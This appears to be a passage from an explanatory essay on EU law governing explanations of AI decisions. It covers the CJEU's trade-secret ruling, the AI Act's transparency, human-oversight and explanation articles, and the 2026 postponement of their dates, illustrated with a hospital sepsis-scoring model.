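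Authorities and courts are better placed to check. The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work. The CJEU also ruled that a company that claims a trade secret, or wants to protect other people's data, must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance.

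An authority with the formula could compare it with the company's explanation. Trained inspectors would then examine the model on behalf of people who have no use for its weights, an arrangement that the apartment experiments suggest. The Vienna court asked whether the authority should also verify the explanation independently, but the CJEU's answer covers only the weighing of interests. Whether anyone makes the comparison may depend on the authority's staff and priorities.

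Scholars are divided over the judgment. An article also titled *Dun & Bradstreet* calls it a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions, because it excludes in-depth technical information and puts them through a burdensome balancing procedure. The criticism about technical information is partly too strong, since an authority or court can still order full or partial disclosure after weighing the interests. The criticism about the procedure is harder to answer, because CK had been in dispute with the agency since at least 2019 over a contract worth €120 a year, and in 2025 the case went back to Vienna for a decision.

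### Interpreting an output and using it appropriately

The GDPR gives rights to the person a decision affects. The AI Act also deals with the people who use a system. It places duties on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, who use it in their work. Most of these duties apply to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists some high-risk systems by use, including recruitment and credit scoring. Others are products, or safety components of products, covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. According to the law firm Cobalt, Annex I covers AI in medical devices, which would normally include a sepsis model.

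Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording. Under Article 13, high-risk systems must be transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups and the data used to train it. Information that helps to explain or interpret outputs is required only "where applicable".

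Article 13 thus does not entitle a hospital to the sepsis model's weights or to an explanation of each score. It mostly requires information about the conditions under which the model works, much like the "seams" that Ehsan and Riedl want designers to reveal. A provider who knows that the model uses the ward code can foresee that reorganising the wards will make it less accurate, and should warn the hospital. Providers must also give the authorities, on request, technical documentation that is more detailed than what deployers receive.

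Article 13 prescribes transparent design and written instructions so that deployers can interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. It does not claim that the first ability produces the second, but it does assume that a deployer with the right information is able to use the output appropriately. This assumption is weaker than the argument that sensemaking secures correct use, because people who are able to use an output well may still fail to do so. In a hospital, the deployer is the hospital itself, and the clinician at the bedside may never see the instructions.

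### What the other articles add

Article 14 deals with the people who oversee a system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable them to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it automatically or too much, a tendency known as automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
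- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The legislators listed automation bias and the ability to override an output separately from correct interpretation, evidently because they thought that someone could understand an output and still rely on it too much, or know that it was wrong and be unable to reject it.

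The Act also addresses some working conditions that stop people from acting on what they know. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who has to follow every score above 70% would hardly have that authority, and "support" could include enough time to check alerts. Deployers must also monitor how the system performs and, if they control the input data, ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy throughout the system's life. These duties would help hospitals notice that a model has become less reliable, even if nobody on the ward can explain its scores.

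Article 14 is less convincing on over-reliance. It requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of this tendency, but awareness may change little. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people accepted 48% of the AI's wrong suggestions even when the design forced them to slow down. The article also requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". A regulator could read this as requiring providers to show how often overseers catch wrong outputs, but the article does not prescribe such a test.

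Article 14 goes further for systems that remotely identify people from biometric data, such as an image of their face, and requires a check of the output itself. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where that law considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule suits face matching because people can compare two faces themselves. It would help less with a sepsis score, which two clinicians could not confirm at the bedside any better than one.

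### The dates after the 2026 amendment

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. Under the original AI Act, they would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

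| Provision | Who benefits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to automated decisions | Already in force |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for Annex III systems (such as credit scoring) | Deployers and the people who oversee a system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for Annex I systems (such as medical devices) | Deployers and the people who oversee a system | 2 August 2028 |
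| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 |

The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so its date of application did not change.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. If a private hospital bought the sepsis model in 2027 and turned the ward into an orthopaedic ward in 2029, the model would become less accurate without any change in its design. The reorganisation alone would not make Articles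 13 and 14 apply.

The amendment also relaxed Article 4, on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains, they now have to help staff develop that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 will still require competent overseers for high-risk systems, but other staff who use the outputs may know less about when to doubt them.

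### Explaining a decision that a person made

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

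Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions in which a person played a real part. Suppose a bank employee considers an applicant's credit score alongside a letter from her employer, and refuses the loan. The bank must explain what part the score played and what else counted. It is less clear whether the bank must also explain why the score was low. If the score was a main element of the decision, an explanation that gave only the number would hardly be meaningful. But Article 86 does not mention the "logic involved", and a bank could argue that it must explain only the decision, not the model, much as Buijsman proposes.

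The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so Radtke's *Right to explanation* asks what Article 86 adds to the GDPR after the judgment in CK's case. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two laws, concludes that Article 86 gives people complementary protection. A paper from the research programme AlgoSoc predicts that its practical effect will be limited, because it is secondary to the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The SCHUFA judgment supports this more sceptical view, because the GDPR already applies if a bank draws strongly on a score. Article 86 therefore matters most where the score had some influence on the result but did not largely determine it.

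Article 111 may narrow the right further. It exempts the "operators" of older systems from the whole Act, and the Act defines operators to include deployers. Read literally, this would also exempt a private bank from Article 86 if its scoring system were unchanged, and the right would have little effect before December 2027. This reading is open to doubt, because the legislators left Article 86's date alone when they postponed the others, and they justified the exemption mainly by providers' need for time.

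EU Law Radar reports that a national court asked the CJEU whether an expert satisfies Article 86 by using professional skill and experience to verify an AI-generated result. If the CJEU says yes, the expert's verification could replace an explanation to the person affected. This would protect people against some wrong results, but it would not tell them what part the system had played, which Article 86 entitles them to know.

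Article 86 might not help the family of Patient B, who died after a score of 62%. It does not apply if the sepsis model is a medical device under Annex I and has no use listed in Annex III. Even where it applies, it gives the right to an explanation to the person subject to the decision and does not mention relatives. The family might suffer what Rebera and colleagues call hermeneutic harm, but to learn about the ward code they would have to rely on other laws or on the hospital's willingness to tell them.
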